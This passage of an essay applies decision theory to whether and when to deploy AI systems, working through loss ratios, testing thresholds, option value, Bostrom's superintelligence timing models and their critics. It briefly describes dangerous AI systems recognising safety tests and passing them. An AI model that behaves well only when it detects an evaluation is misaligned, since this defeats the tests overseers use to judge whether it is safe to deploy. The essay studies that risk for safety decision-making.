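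The threshold also depends on which step the developer is considering. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so wrongly judging the model safe probably does more harm there than in a small trial that the developer can stop. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about delegation. It models a person deciding whether to let an AI system choose for her when she is unsure of its beliefs and aims. To prefer its choices on every possible decision, she would need to regard its values as almost perfectly aligned with her own. But she can reasonably delegate one kind of decision to a system whose aims differ somewhat from hers if it is accurate enough or can do things she cannot, as people already do with financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The model assumes that both parties consistently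 maximise expected value, which real AI systems may not do.

### When another test is worth running

So far the developer has had two choices, but it can often run another test before deciding. Doctors have the same option when they suspect a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probability thresholds that determine when a test is worth doing. Below the lower threshold, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without further tests. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

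For an AI system the order is reversed, because a high probability that it is unsafe is a reason to hold back. Suppose the developer's loss ratio is 20, and it can run one more red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A successful attack would multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by 9, and a clean result would divide them by 9. If the odds are already below 1 to 180, even a successful attack would leave them under the threshold of 1 to 20, so the developer can proceed without the campaign. If they are above 9 to 20, even a clean result would leave them over the threshold, so it should hold back. The campaign can change the decision only if the probability that the system is unsafe is between about 0.6% and 31%.

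The middle zone narrows as the campaign becomes worse at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones:

| Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Proceed without testing below | Hold back without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 90% | 85% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the last row, the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, so both limits equal the ordinary action threshold. The same thing happens in the medical formulas in a 2023 review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If a test comes back positive as often in healthy patients as in sick ones, its error rates cancel out of both formulas and leave a single threshold for treatment. A developer whose tests can no longer distinguish the two kinds of model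 should therefore stop testing and compare the probability it already has with its threshold.

The medical model deals with one final test, but several weak tests together can change a decision that none of them would change alone. In the running example, a single clean series lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 20% to about 17%. That would not change the decision of a developer with a loss ratio of 20, but thirteen clean series would. The developer should therefore ask whether the whole testing programme could change its decision, rather than judge each series on its own.

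Further testing can still be worthwhile after the developer crosses its threshold. With a loss ratio of 10, the developer would rather proceed after six clean series than hold back for good. But a seventh series has about a 1% chance of exposing a fault, and finding one would avert a loss ten times that of a false alarm. The series is therefore worth running if the loss from running it, including the delay, is less than about a tenth of the loss from a false alarm. After twenty clean series, that limit falls to about half a percent. Here the middle zone closes gradually, as the chance of finding a fault shrinks toward zero.

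Experience in medicine also suggests that people set these thresholds poorly by instinct. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless its probability were at least 20% to 50%. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. A threshold of 50% implies that failing to treat a sick patient is no worse than treating a healthy one, while 2.5% implies that it is 39 times worse. Thresholds calculated from the doctors' own estimates of each harm were roughly the same as those calculated from published figures, so the discrepancy seems to arise when people combine the estimates.

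One explanation de Rooij and colleagues consider is that doctors weigh a death they cause through unnecessary treatment more heavily than one they fail to prevent. A developer with the same tendency would hold back more often than its own estimates justify, although commercial pressure may well push it the other way. It could guard against both by writing down its loss ratio before it sees the test results.

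### Belief, action and the cost of error

Some people will feel that nobody should proceed without knowing that a system is safe, even if a comparison of losses favours proceeding. William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) is the best-known defence of a standard like this. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship due to carry emigrants. The owner talks himself out of them, partly by recalling how many voyages the ship has survived, and sincerely believes that it is seaworthy. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford considered him guilty of the deaths because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

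A developer that treats a good record as a reason to stop looking for faults is making the shipowner's mistake. But the shipowner could have resolved his doubt by having the ship overhauled, and chose not to. The case is less clear when no feasible inspection would help. Clifford accepted that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because the results of acting can provide better evidence. On this view, a developer might be entitled to proceed at 4.7%, but not to tell itself or the public that the system is safe.

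The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and that Clifford had simply put avoiding error first. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James argued that when a choice is forced, meaning that there is no third course, leaving the question open is itself a decision and carries its own risk of losing the truth.

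The choice between proceeding and holding back is forced in James's sense, since a developer that postpones its decision is holding back in the meantime. This is a good reason to count the loss from a false alarm. If that loss were zero, the loss ratio would be infinite and the threshold would be 0%, so nobody could proceed while any doubt remained. But James does not help us decide how large the loss is. He was defending religious belief, and he thought that scientists could usually wait for evidence. He also claimed only a right to believe "at our own risk", whereas an AI developer's mistake may harm the system's users and people who never chose to use it.

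In the twentieth century the argument turned to whether scientists should consider the consequences of error at all. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they have to. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how probable it had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before the Manhattan Project scientists would set it off, and whether they had consciously considered how high that probability should be.

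Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that how bad a mistake is depends on what people do with the hypothesis. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch once and for all, at least one of them may get the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let decision-makers apply their own values.

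A developer could divide the work the same way. Its testing team would report the probability that a system is unsafe, and its board would choose a loss ratio for each proposed use. If the probability were 4.7%, the board might approve internal use, where the loss ratio is 10, but refuse to publish the weights, where it is 100. The testers would not need to know which use the board was considering.

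Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

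I think Jeffrey is right about who should choose the loss ratio.

The board answers for the consequences, and if testers quietly added their own caution to the probability, the board could not tell how much caution it was getting. But Rudner's objection matters in the running example, where no test supports choosing 3% over 4% for undetectable faults. With a loss ratio of 20, the tester who picks that number has effectively made the decision. The testers should therefore tell the board both the probability and which of their judgements could reverse the result.

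### Whose lives count

The loss ratio depends on values as well as facts, and for the most extreme risks the choice of values can move the threshold from nearly 100% to almost zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how high the threshold can go. It compares immediately launching AI far more capable than people with never launching it. An unsafe launch would kill everyone, while a safe one would bring medicine that keeps people as healthy as 20-year-olds.

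Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without such AI. With it, they would have about 1,400, because healthy people in their early twenties have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%. In the terms used here, each person loses 40 years of life from a false clearance and 1,360 from a false alarm, so the loss ratio is about 0.03. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it.

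The 97% threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If safe AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. The calculation also counts a year in the distant future the same as next year. Elsewhere, Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually to represent people who care less about the distant future. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 present ones and 1,400 are worth about 33, which lowers the threshold to 44%. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so many evidently value additional years less the more they have.

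The calculation counts only people already alive. Bostrom leaves the effect on future generations for later work, though he says he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can in theory be best for them if delay makes extinction less likely. Future people would lose everything if humanity died out, but might lose little if a safe version of the technology arrived some decades later. Counting them therefore adds much more to the harm of a false clearance than to the harm of a false alarm.

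To see how much difference this makes, suppose each future person would live for 70 years. Suppose also that if we hold back, everyone now alive loses the full 1,360 years but later generations lose nothing, because they get the technology eventually.

| Future people for each person now alive | Loss ratio | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 16% |
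| 1,000 | 52 | 1.9% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that holding back is temporary. If holding back meant that nobody ever got the technology, future people would also miss their chance of a 1,400-year life, and the threshold would return to about 95%. Some philosophers would also reject the table's premise because they think people who never come to exist lose nothing. Someone who accepts a 50% risk and someone who rejects a 2% risk may therefore agree about everything an AI system is likely to do.

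### When some people gain and others bear the risk

The threshold varies even among people now alive. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and secure. With future years discounted at 3%, his go/no-go comparison puts the highest acceptable risk at about 87% for someone with a remaining life expectancy of 5 years and about 34% for someone with 60. A single launch decision cannot suit both, whereas a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only his or her own life.

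A developer's private losses may also be quite different from everyone else's. Suppose the loss ratio for society as a whole is 20, but the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm from a false clearance and all of the loss from a false alarm. Its loss ratio would be 4 and its threshold 20%. In the running example, the developer would proceed without running any further series, while society would want thirteen more. Clifford's shipowner was in a similar position, because he had insurance and the emigrants did not.

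William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes stricter rules for such decisions in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He wants independent reviewers to check the case for proceeding, and he would not let people with vast amounts of money or power at stake decide alone. He also distrusts the judgement of those who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they may find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong.

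Saunders would also require a wide margin. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not justify a risk to others, he writes, but benefits ten times as large perhaps could, if the decision-makers are confident that their calculations are not wrong by a factor of ten. Requiring expected benefits to be m times expected costs changes the action threshold to

**p ≤ 1/(1 + m × L)**

A tenfold margin therefore has the same effect as multiplying the loss ratio by ten. In the running example, a developer with a loss ratio of 10 would have to act as if the ratio were 100, and could never proceed based on its tests.

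If the original loss ratio was right, the margin would sometimes make the developer hold back even when the expected loss from doing so was almost ten times the expected loss from proceeding. The margin makes more sense if developers tend to underestimate harms to other people, or if harming someone without their consent is worse than failing to help someone else. But a developer that has already raised its loss ratio for these reasons should not add the margin as well, or it will count the same concern twice.

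A margin also has a limited effect when the underlying values favour proceeding. A tenfold margin lowers the threshold in Bostrom's undiscounted comparison only from 97% to 77%. Saunders thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first atomic test. To get from 77% to 0.1%, a decision-maker would have to change the losses being compared, for instance by counting future generations or giving much more weight to harm done without consent.

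## How long to wait for more evidence

A developer can use the action threshold to judge whether proceeding today is better than never proceeding. Often the developer could also proceed later, after more tests or safety work. Waiting can reduce the chance of clearing an unsafe system, but it also delays the benefits of a safe one, and other dangers continue in the meantime.

### When to stop testing

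While working on industrial quality control during the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a standard method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. Inspectors had usually fixed the number of items to test in advance. In Wald's sequential test, the inspector multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the results so far, updating the product after each item. If the product crosses an upper limit, the inspector rejects the batch, and if it crosses a lower limit, the inspector accepts it. Otherwise, testing continues. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

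The right limits depend on the loss from each kind of error and the loss from making another observation. Another test is worth running only if it is expected to avert more loss, directly or by leading to further tests, than running it would cause. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds apply this idea to a single final test, and Wald's method extends it to any number of tests.

In the running example, suppose the loss ratio is 10 and each test series causes a loss, mostly through delay, equal to 2% of the loss from a false alarm. The developer should then stop testing after 14 clean series, when the chance that the system is unsafe is 4.5%. If the loss per series is only 0.5%, the developer should continue to 20 clean series, when that chance is 3.8%. At 5% per series, the developer should not start testing, because the combined loss from the tests and the remaining risk would be greater than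 the loss from giving up on the system.

The developer always stops before reaching the 3.6% risk floor, because the last reductions in risk don't justify the testing they require. A developer whose tests have a likelihood ratio of 1 would test forever if it had resolved to continue until it crossed one of Wald's limits, because its running total never moves. It can avoid this by testing only while the expected benefit justifies another test.

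### The value of keeping a choice open

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 in work on irreversible environmental damage, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on the kinds of work that are hard to automate, summarises their point that treating an irreversible decision as a one-off choice undervalues the ability to respond to new information.

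For example, suppose a system has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe and the loss ratio is 20. The action threshold is 4.8%, so proceeding is slightly better than never using the system. Now suppose that in a year researchers will have a new inspection method that exposes half of all faults. Waiting for it would halve the expected loss from a false clearance, a reduction equal to 45% of the loss from a false alarm (0.5 × 4.5% × 20). The developer should therefore wait unless a year's delay is nearly half as bad as never using the system.

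Most of the gain from waiting disappears if the developer can proceed now, inspect the system in a year and withdraw it before it does serious harm. Option value is therefore a stronger argument against publishing weights, which cannot be withdrawn, than against offering the same model through a service the developer controls.

A small trial can also be better than waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a firm considering AI: deploy it at once at a cost the firm cannot recover, run a limited pilot, or wait. Waiting keeps the choice open, but the firm learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot costs something but provides that knowledge. The paper repeats a caution from earlier research that this reasoning applies only when the possible loss is limited and a real decision remains to be made later. Even a small release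 of a very dangerous system may risk an unlimited loss, and a company that will go ahead whatever the result has no real decision left to make.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise about whether to cut carbon emissions now or wait to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and tipping points are close, cutting emissions early is better, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Similarly, if a developer holds back a safe AI system that would have saved lives, the people who die during the delay cannot be brought back. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of better information does not always justify more caution today, even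 when damage accumulates. Whether it does depends partly on people's attitudes to risk.

### A rule for when to launch

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. It follows one that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model. Suppose a launch either ends in catastrophe or permanently removes the other dangers we face. The *background hazard*, h, is the yearly chance of losing what is at stake from those other dangers while we wait. Safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch, r, towards a floor, f, and closes the remaining gap at a rate of k per year. If the risk starts at r₀, then after t years it is

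**r = f + (r₀ − f) × e^(−kt)**

Here the risk itself falls because people are making the system safer, whereas in the running example the system was fixed and clean tests changed only what the developer knew about it.

To succeed, we must both survive until the launch and launch safely, which has probability e^(−ht) × (1 − r). Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of k × (r − f) per year. It also exposes us to the background hazard, which costs h × (1 − r) per year, because we lose only the launches that would have succeeded. The best moment is when the two are equal:

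**k × (r − f) = h × (1 − r)**

Solving for r gives the risk at which to launch:

**r = (h + kf) / (h + k)**

It is better to wait above this level and to launch at or below it. The following example assumes a background hazard of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Floor (f) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | None | 4.8% | 11.8 years |
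| 20% a year | 5% | 9.5% | 11.5 years |
| 3% a year | None | 25% | 23 years |
| 0.5% a year | None | 67% | None |

In the first row, waiting almost twelve years raises the overall chance of success from 50% to about 85%. A floor of 5% hardly changes the wait but doubles the risk at launch, because progress slows as the risk approaches the floor.

Surprisingly, the best choice under the rule in the last row is to launch at once, despite the 50% risk. With progress of 0.5% a year, waiting a year would lower the launch risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, to 49.75%. During that year, the background hazard would reduce the chance of success by about half a point, and the trade-off would be equally bad in each further year.

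The answer also depends on which losses we count. If only human extinction counts, and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, then with k at 20% and no floor, the rule gives a launch risk of 0.5%. If we instead count the death of a person who has 40 years left to live on average, the yearly hazard from ordinary causes is about 2.5%, and the rule gives a launch risk of 11%. A government that fears defeat by a rival may see an even larger hazard in waiting, and so accept a risk that would be far too high for humanity as a whole.

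### Fast and slow progress in Bostrom's model

Bostrom uses the individual's hazard. His calculation in the previous section, in which launching raised life expectancy at any risk below 97%, compared launching now with never launching. His timing model lets safety work lower the risk first. People die at a yearly rate of 1/40 before a successful launch and 1/1,400 after it, and the aim is to maximise the average remaining life of people now alive. The best risk at which to launch has almost the same form as in the rule above:

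**r = (1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + k)**

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, this gives about 19%. The table shows some of the waiting times Bostrom reports.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
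| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and waiting longer gains little. When it is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. The longest waits come in between, when progress is slow but still reduces the risk enough to justify the delay.

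These two reasons for launching early lead to very different risks. If the risk starts at 50%, a developer that removes 90% of the risk each year launches when it has fallen to about 1%, while a developer that removes 1% a year launches with the risk still at 50%.

The result for slow progress also depends on how people value the distant future. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%. A developer that starts at 50% therefore has to wait until the risk falls. It should wait 29 years if it removes 1% of the risk a year and 142 years if it removes 0.1%, and it should never launch if it makes no progress. A developer that starts at 20% is already below the limit and should still launch at once when progress is slow.

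Bostrom then adds two assumptions that partly offset each other. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, people lose more by waiting, and the best launch date moves earlier. If people value extra years less the more they already have, they have less reason to gamble, and the date moves later. With both assumptions and the 3% discount rate, a developer that starts with a 50% risk and removes 1% of that risk a year should wait 4.4 years.

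### Pausing after the system exists

The rate of progress in safety work may change over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress before a system exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

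In one scenario, the system already exists, and safety work removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, about 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends when that yearly rate drops.

This pattern can even justify building the system sooner and then pausing before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work removes only 5% of the risk a year until the system exists. If the developer could freely choose when to build and launch it, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to build it immediately, then wait about 1.3 years before launching.

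The case for hurrying depends on the assumed burst of progress, and Bostrom gives reasons to expect one but no measurements. Researchers do learn things from a finished model that they could not learn from its predecessors, but each new generation has tended to be better at recognising tests, which makes some of that learning harder. If a developer hurried and the burst did not come, it would reach the dangerous stage sooner and with less safety work done. The plan also requires the developer to pause at that stage, even though competitors may be close behind. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are currently only months ahead.

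### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom also models a developer that, unlike in the earlier models, does not know how risky its system is and has to find out. When the system first becomes available, its risk of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk as in the previous model. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

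The seven possible risks average 50% at the start. Safety work reduces each of them by a fifth, which brings the average to 40%. By Bayes' rule, passing the first test lowers the average to about 24%, because the riskier versions would probably have failed. Failing the test raises it to about 64%. After each result, the developer either launches or keeps working, depending on how far the risk has fallen and what it now believes.

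The solution to this problem is a policy for responding to results, with no fixed launch date. Systems that keep passing launch early and systems that keep failing launch late. Compared with the best fixed pause, the policy can lead to an earlier or a later launch on average:

| Scenario | Average launch, fixed pause | Average launch, with tests | Risk at launch, fixed pause | Risk at launch, with tests |
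|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, slower later progress (5% a year) | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| System exists now, faster later progress (10% a year) | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| System 5 years away, 10% progress a year until then | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the second row, tests slightly raise the average risk at launch but improve the expected outcome, because the developer no longer has to delay every system because of the worst ones. The gains in Bostrom's measure of expected benefit are small, at most 3.6% across his eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

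The assumed tests are better than real ones in one important respect, though. A system with a 76% risk fails them 76% of the time, so no very dangerous system is good at passing them. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and always passed, the same policy would launch it early, possibly sooner than a fixed pause would. The model has no equivalent of the running example's 3% for undetectable faults, so a developer that wanted to use such a policy would have to add one.

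Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect what they do. A company that has already announced a launch date may find this difficult.

### Objections to Bostrom's models

Most critics of these models object that they count only people already alive. Bostrom published them on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter reran the first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. A small sacrifice makes such a large difference because life expectancy is very long and changes little near its peak, so delaying the launch by several years shortens it by only a small fraction.

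Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, argued that the models misrepresent even the people they count, since many people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom had considered concern for relatives and thought it might roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they want an earlier one for hers. That reasoning does not cover the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that people have this wish but left it for later work, along with the interests of future generations.

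Bostrom also said that he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter. He considers it one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this defence allows Bostrom to disown recommendations that readers will take from the paper anyway, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk. In reply to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that we can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. That is true, but a calculation based on average life expectancy cannot show that people would agree to the gamble.

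Critics also object that the models treat launch as almost the only way to avoid death. If ordinary medicine could greatly extend life, people would lose less by waiting. If it doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, and safety progress were 10% a year, the formula above would give a launch risk of 10% instead of 19%. A developer starting at 50% risk would wait about 15 years instead of 9.

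Bostrom does examine lower death rates. In the scenario where the system already exists and later progress is 5% a year, he supposes the death rate falls immediately to 1/1,400. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One critic complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although Bostrom accepts that it could delay the best launch date considerably. Bostrom replies that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that few people have chosen to have their bodies preserved by freezing, which critics had suggested as another alternative. He also thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he counts as another reason to pause late if we pause at all.

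A third criticism is that the risk at launch is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the first timing model implies launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Waiting another forty years would lower it to about 4%, but at the assumed death rate only 37% of the people alive at the nine-year mark would still be alive. A commenter compared the earlier launch to a plan that would certainly kill 32% of people so that the rest could live far longer. Both have the same effect on average life expectancy, and the commenter thought most people would find the plan horrifying. The launch is arguably worse, because it could kill everyone and so prevent any future generations.

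Bostrom answered that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to progress, even if the expected outcomes are equal. He also said that his simplest calculation shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. But the risk at launch can also be high in his more complex models. In the version with discounting, better lives after launch and diminishing value for extra years, a developer that starts with a 50% risk and removes 10% of the risk each year launches when the risk is still 21%.

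The same commenter suggested that a developer following the models might never launch. If the best plan today is to wait three years, a developer that repeats the calculation next year might again find that it should wait three years. This objection fails for the first timing model, which sets a fixed level of risk at which to launch. A year of safety work brings the developer closer to that level, so the remaining wait is two years.

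### When slow progress means a longer wait

Bostrom's result depends on particular assumptions, so it is not a general argument that developers should go ahead if safety research is going badly. The background hazard must be substantial, launching must be the main way to remove it, and a failed launch must be little worse than never launching. The developer must also be fairly sure that progress will stay slow.

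The comparison with never launching limits how much risk slow progress can justify. Without a floor, the rule derived above gives a launch risk that approaches 100% as progress approaches zero, because anyone who waits forever will certainly lose everything eventually. In Bostrom's model the limit is 97%, and discounting lowers it to 44%. In the previous section's illustration, counting 100 future people for each person now alive lowered it to 16%. Under the 16% limit, a developer facing a 20% risk would have to wait for the risk to fall, however slowly it fell. If safety work had stopped reducing the risk, the developer would again compare its estimate with its action threshold.

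A fixed limit on risk has the same effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that caps the chance of catastrophe in any month. The cap stays the same when safety research proves difficult, so a developer needs more months of work to meet it. In the simple model above, with a starting risk of 50%, no floor and a ceiling of 5%, the wait is about 11.5 years when k is 20% and about 460 years when k is 0.5%. Under the earlier rule, the system would have been launched at once when k is 0.5%.

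Gan's own example covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months in total. The regulator also wants the transition finished within 30 months, to stay ahead of a rival. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline.

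If productivity is somewhat higher, one plan that can work is to spend the first year only on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the developer can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety work. At 69% of the assumed productivity, this plan just meets the ceiling and leaves an 8% overall risk of catastrophe. Gan's benchmark is a 75% risk at full speed.

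These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The example also shows a danger in postponing all safety work until the system exists, since a pause cannot undo a breach of the ceiling that happened before the pause began.

Uncertainty about the rate of progress, k, is a reason to wait. Under the simple rule, with a starting risk of 50%, a background hazard of 1% and no floor, a developer that launches now has a 50% chance of success. If nobody knows whether k is 0.5% or 20%, but one year of research would be enough to tell, the developer could wait a year and then decide. If progress proves slow, it can launch then with a 49.7% chance of success. If progress proves fast, it can keep working and raise its chance to about 85%. Waiting the year is therefore worthwhile if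 the chance of fast progress is above about 0.7%.

Option value also applies to what the developer might learn about the pace of safety research. Slow progress is a reason to launch immediately only if the developer is very confident that progress will stay slow. The argument for waiting is weaker if a year of research would reveal little about that pace, or if a rival would launch a more dangerous system in the meantime.

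## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

The action threshold and the rules for waiting both require a probability that the system is unsafe. In the running example, that probability depends on the 3% the developer assigned to faults that no available test reveals, and the developer has no evidence that 3% is a better estimate than 1% or 8%. Yet with a loss ratio of 20, raising the estimate from 3% to 4% reverses the decision.

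### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), called uncertainty that we can measure "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind we can't. In a passage that Burgin quotes, Knight says that with risk we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, either by calculation or from past experience. An insurer that has covered a million houses faces risk. A developer with one new model, which differs from earlier models in ways nobody can measure, is much closer to Knight's uncertainty. *‘We simply do not know’*, an article about regulation under this kind of uncertainty, distinguishes such uncertainty from ignorance, in which we cannot even list the possible harms. The developer in the example is partly ignorant too, since its 3% includes failures nobody has thought of.

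People often treat known and unknown odds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an example by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are maximising their expected winnings, the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A preference for known odds would explain both choices.

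An *imprecise probability* is a range of probabilities, used when the evidence does not support a single number. It can be thought of as a committee whose members each hold a single probability and update it by Bayes' rule. The committee believes only what all its members agree on. A range can distinguish a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses from a coin that nobody has tossed, whereas a single probability of heads might be 50% for both. However, the limits of the range are also judgements that someone has to defend.

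### The running example with a range

Suppose the developer still gives an 80% probability to the system being safe, but will say only that the probability of an undetectable fault, u, is somewhere between 0 and 10%. The probability of a detectable fault is then 20% − u. After n clean series, the probability that the system is unsafe is

**((20 − u) × 0.8ⁿ + u) / (80 + (20 − u) × 0.8ⁿ + u)**

| Clean series | If u is 0% | If u is 3% | If u is 10% |
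|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

Before testing, the committee members all agree that the system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Clean tests make all of them more confident that it is safe, but by different amounts, so they end up disagreeing by 11 percentage points. More tests of the same kind will not bring them back into agreement.

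### Belief inertia

If the starting range of probabilities is wide enough, even good evidence may not narrow it. Suppose the committee's opinions about whether a system is unsafe cover everything between 0 and 100%. The developer runs ten independent tests, each able to expose half of all unsafe systems, and the system passes all ten. Each member's odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 1,024. A member who started at 50% is now at about 0.1%, but one who started at odds of 1,024 to 1 that it was unsafe is now at 50%, and one who started at a million to one is still at 99.9%. The committee's opinions still cover everything between 0 and 100%. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

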